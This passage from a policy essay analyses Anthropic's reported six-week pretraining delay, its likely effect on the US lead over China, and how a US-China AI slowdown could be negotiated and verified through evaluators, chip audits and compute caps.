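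Anthropic soon provided a test case. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for new legislation and said the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

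Six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of that lead. But the company's other research continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of only two to three days for how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, although Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. Three days is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. The delay also affects only one company, so the national lead may not shrink at all if a competitor releases an equally good model on time.

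Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect. If the rule applied throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

None of these figures shows how much lead the United States needs. A sufficiency standard would calculate what it can spare:

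spare lead = current lead − lead that defenders need

If American companies are six to 12 months ahead and defenders need nine months to prepare for a new model, the spare lead is between minus three and plus three months. If defenders need only three months, the spare lead is three to nine months, which easily leaves room for a six-week delay. So faster patching would give the United States more room to slow down.

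Lifland doubts that any spare lead would be enough. Lifland thinks making superintelligence very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a September 2026 article by Hal Brands for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls for restraint from Beijing in return. Gewirtz and Sheehan, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), think neither country is ready to slow down, though they see plenty for the two to discuss.

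### What each side is asking for

The six-week delay does well on two of the three tests. A Chinese company could also wait until its models were better protected and better aligned, without taking anything away from anyone. The announcement is weaker on the stopping point because it gives a minimum length for the delay and two aims, but no level of security or alignment at which training may begin.

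Amodei's wider strategy fails the adoption test because it requires preventing authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and two rivals cannot both be first. The strategy also keeps export controls on chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a chip security bill among three bills that Amodei supports. Chip controls pass the weakening test only if they restrict China's ability to attack without restricting what it needs for defence. This is hard to achieve because the people defending a Chinese hospital need chips too.

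The plan to slow down and stay ahead has the same difficulty. It limits how much of its advantage the United States uses, but China could not adopt the same plan at the same time. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if China refuses a mutual slowdown. Such a threat is different from a standard that requires weakening a rival, provided the United States would drop the threat once China agreed to terms both could accept.

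Much would depend on how negotiators wrote the limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. If the United States and China both accepted that cap, the United States would still have about eight times as much research compute, whereas accepting the same absolute limit would make them equal. China therefore has a reason to prefer an absolute limit, and the United States a percentage cap. A limit based on what each country needs to pass its protective tests would avoid a fight over the ratio, though the two governments would still have to agree on the tests.

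### What a rival would have to see

A rival has little reason to believe a government that says it wants only enough AI capability for its own security. Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model of two players who each gain by cheating on the other, to show that states cooperate more readily when being cheated harms them less. A country whose essential services can withstand an attack loses less if its rival breaks a promise, so defence makes an agreement easier to accept, though each side will still want evidence that the other is keeping to it.

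Buying defences is weak evidence of good intentions. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, explains that when defence has the advantage, every state adopts defensive forces, so other states can learn little about a state's motives from them. To prove its motives, a state then has to make a large concession, which may endanger it. Montgomery finds that states can avoid this risk only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

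In AI, a government can reveal more through what it gives up. When an American agency finds a flaw in software used in both the United States and China, it can report the flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret for use in attacks. Reporting it protects hospitals in both countries, but the United States loses a means of attack. Chinese officials could count the flaws the United States reported, but not the ones it kept secret.

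They would also want to know whether a slowdown was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably reveal a fake pause. Amodei's answer is *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists with much the same access as employees. The September essay describes them as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. They could catch a company that misled the public. But a Chinese official might not trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and few companies would give a Chinese inspector an employee's access.

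Auditors could instead check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) warn in the supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that basic audits would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That margin could let American developers hide far more chips than Chinese ones, because they have more compute. The five leading American developers average 1.37 million B300 equivalents each. If the error is 6 percent of all their compute, each could hide about 82,000, or 63 percent of what a leading Chinese developer has in total. A Chinese developer could hide about 8,000. An audit that satisfied Washington could therefore leave Beijing worried, so negotiators may need to set the permitted error as a number of chips rather than a percentage.

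Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually inspect data centres. A program could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was creating dangerous new models, so no foreign inspector would see company secrets. Both countries would first have to trust the program.

A rival would need to see the standard's list of protective functions, the passing level for each and the rule for revising them. It would also need to see what the government does after meeting the standard. If the government met every requirement and then asked for twice as many chips on security grounds without naming a new threat, the rival could reasonably conclude that the standard was a pretext.

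The government cannot publish a full exercise report, because attackers could use it to choose which hospital to target. It could publish the method and the national result but keep the names of the failing services secret. A rival would still have to take the result partly on trust, but it could check the method, the budget and the number of flaws reported.
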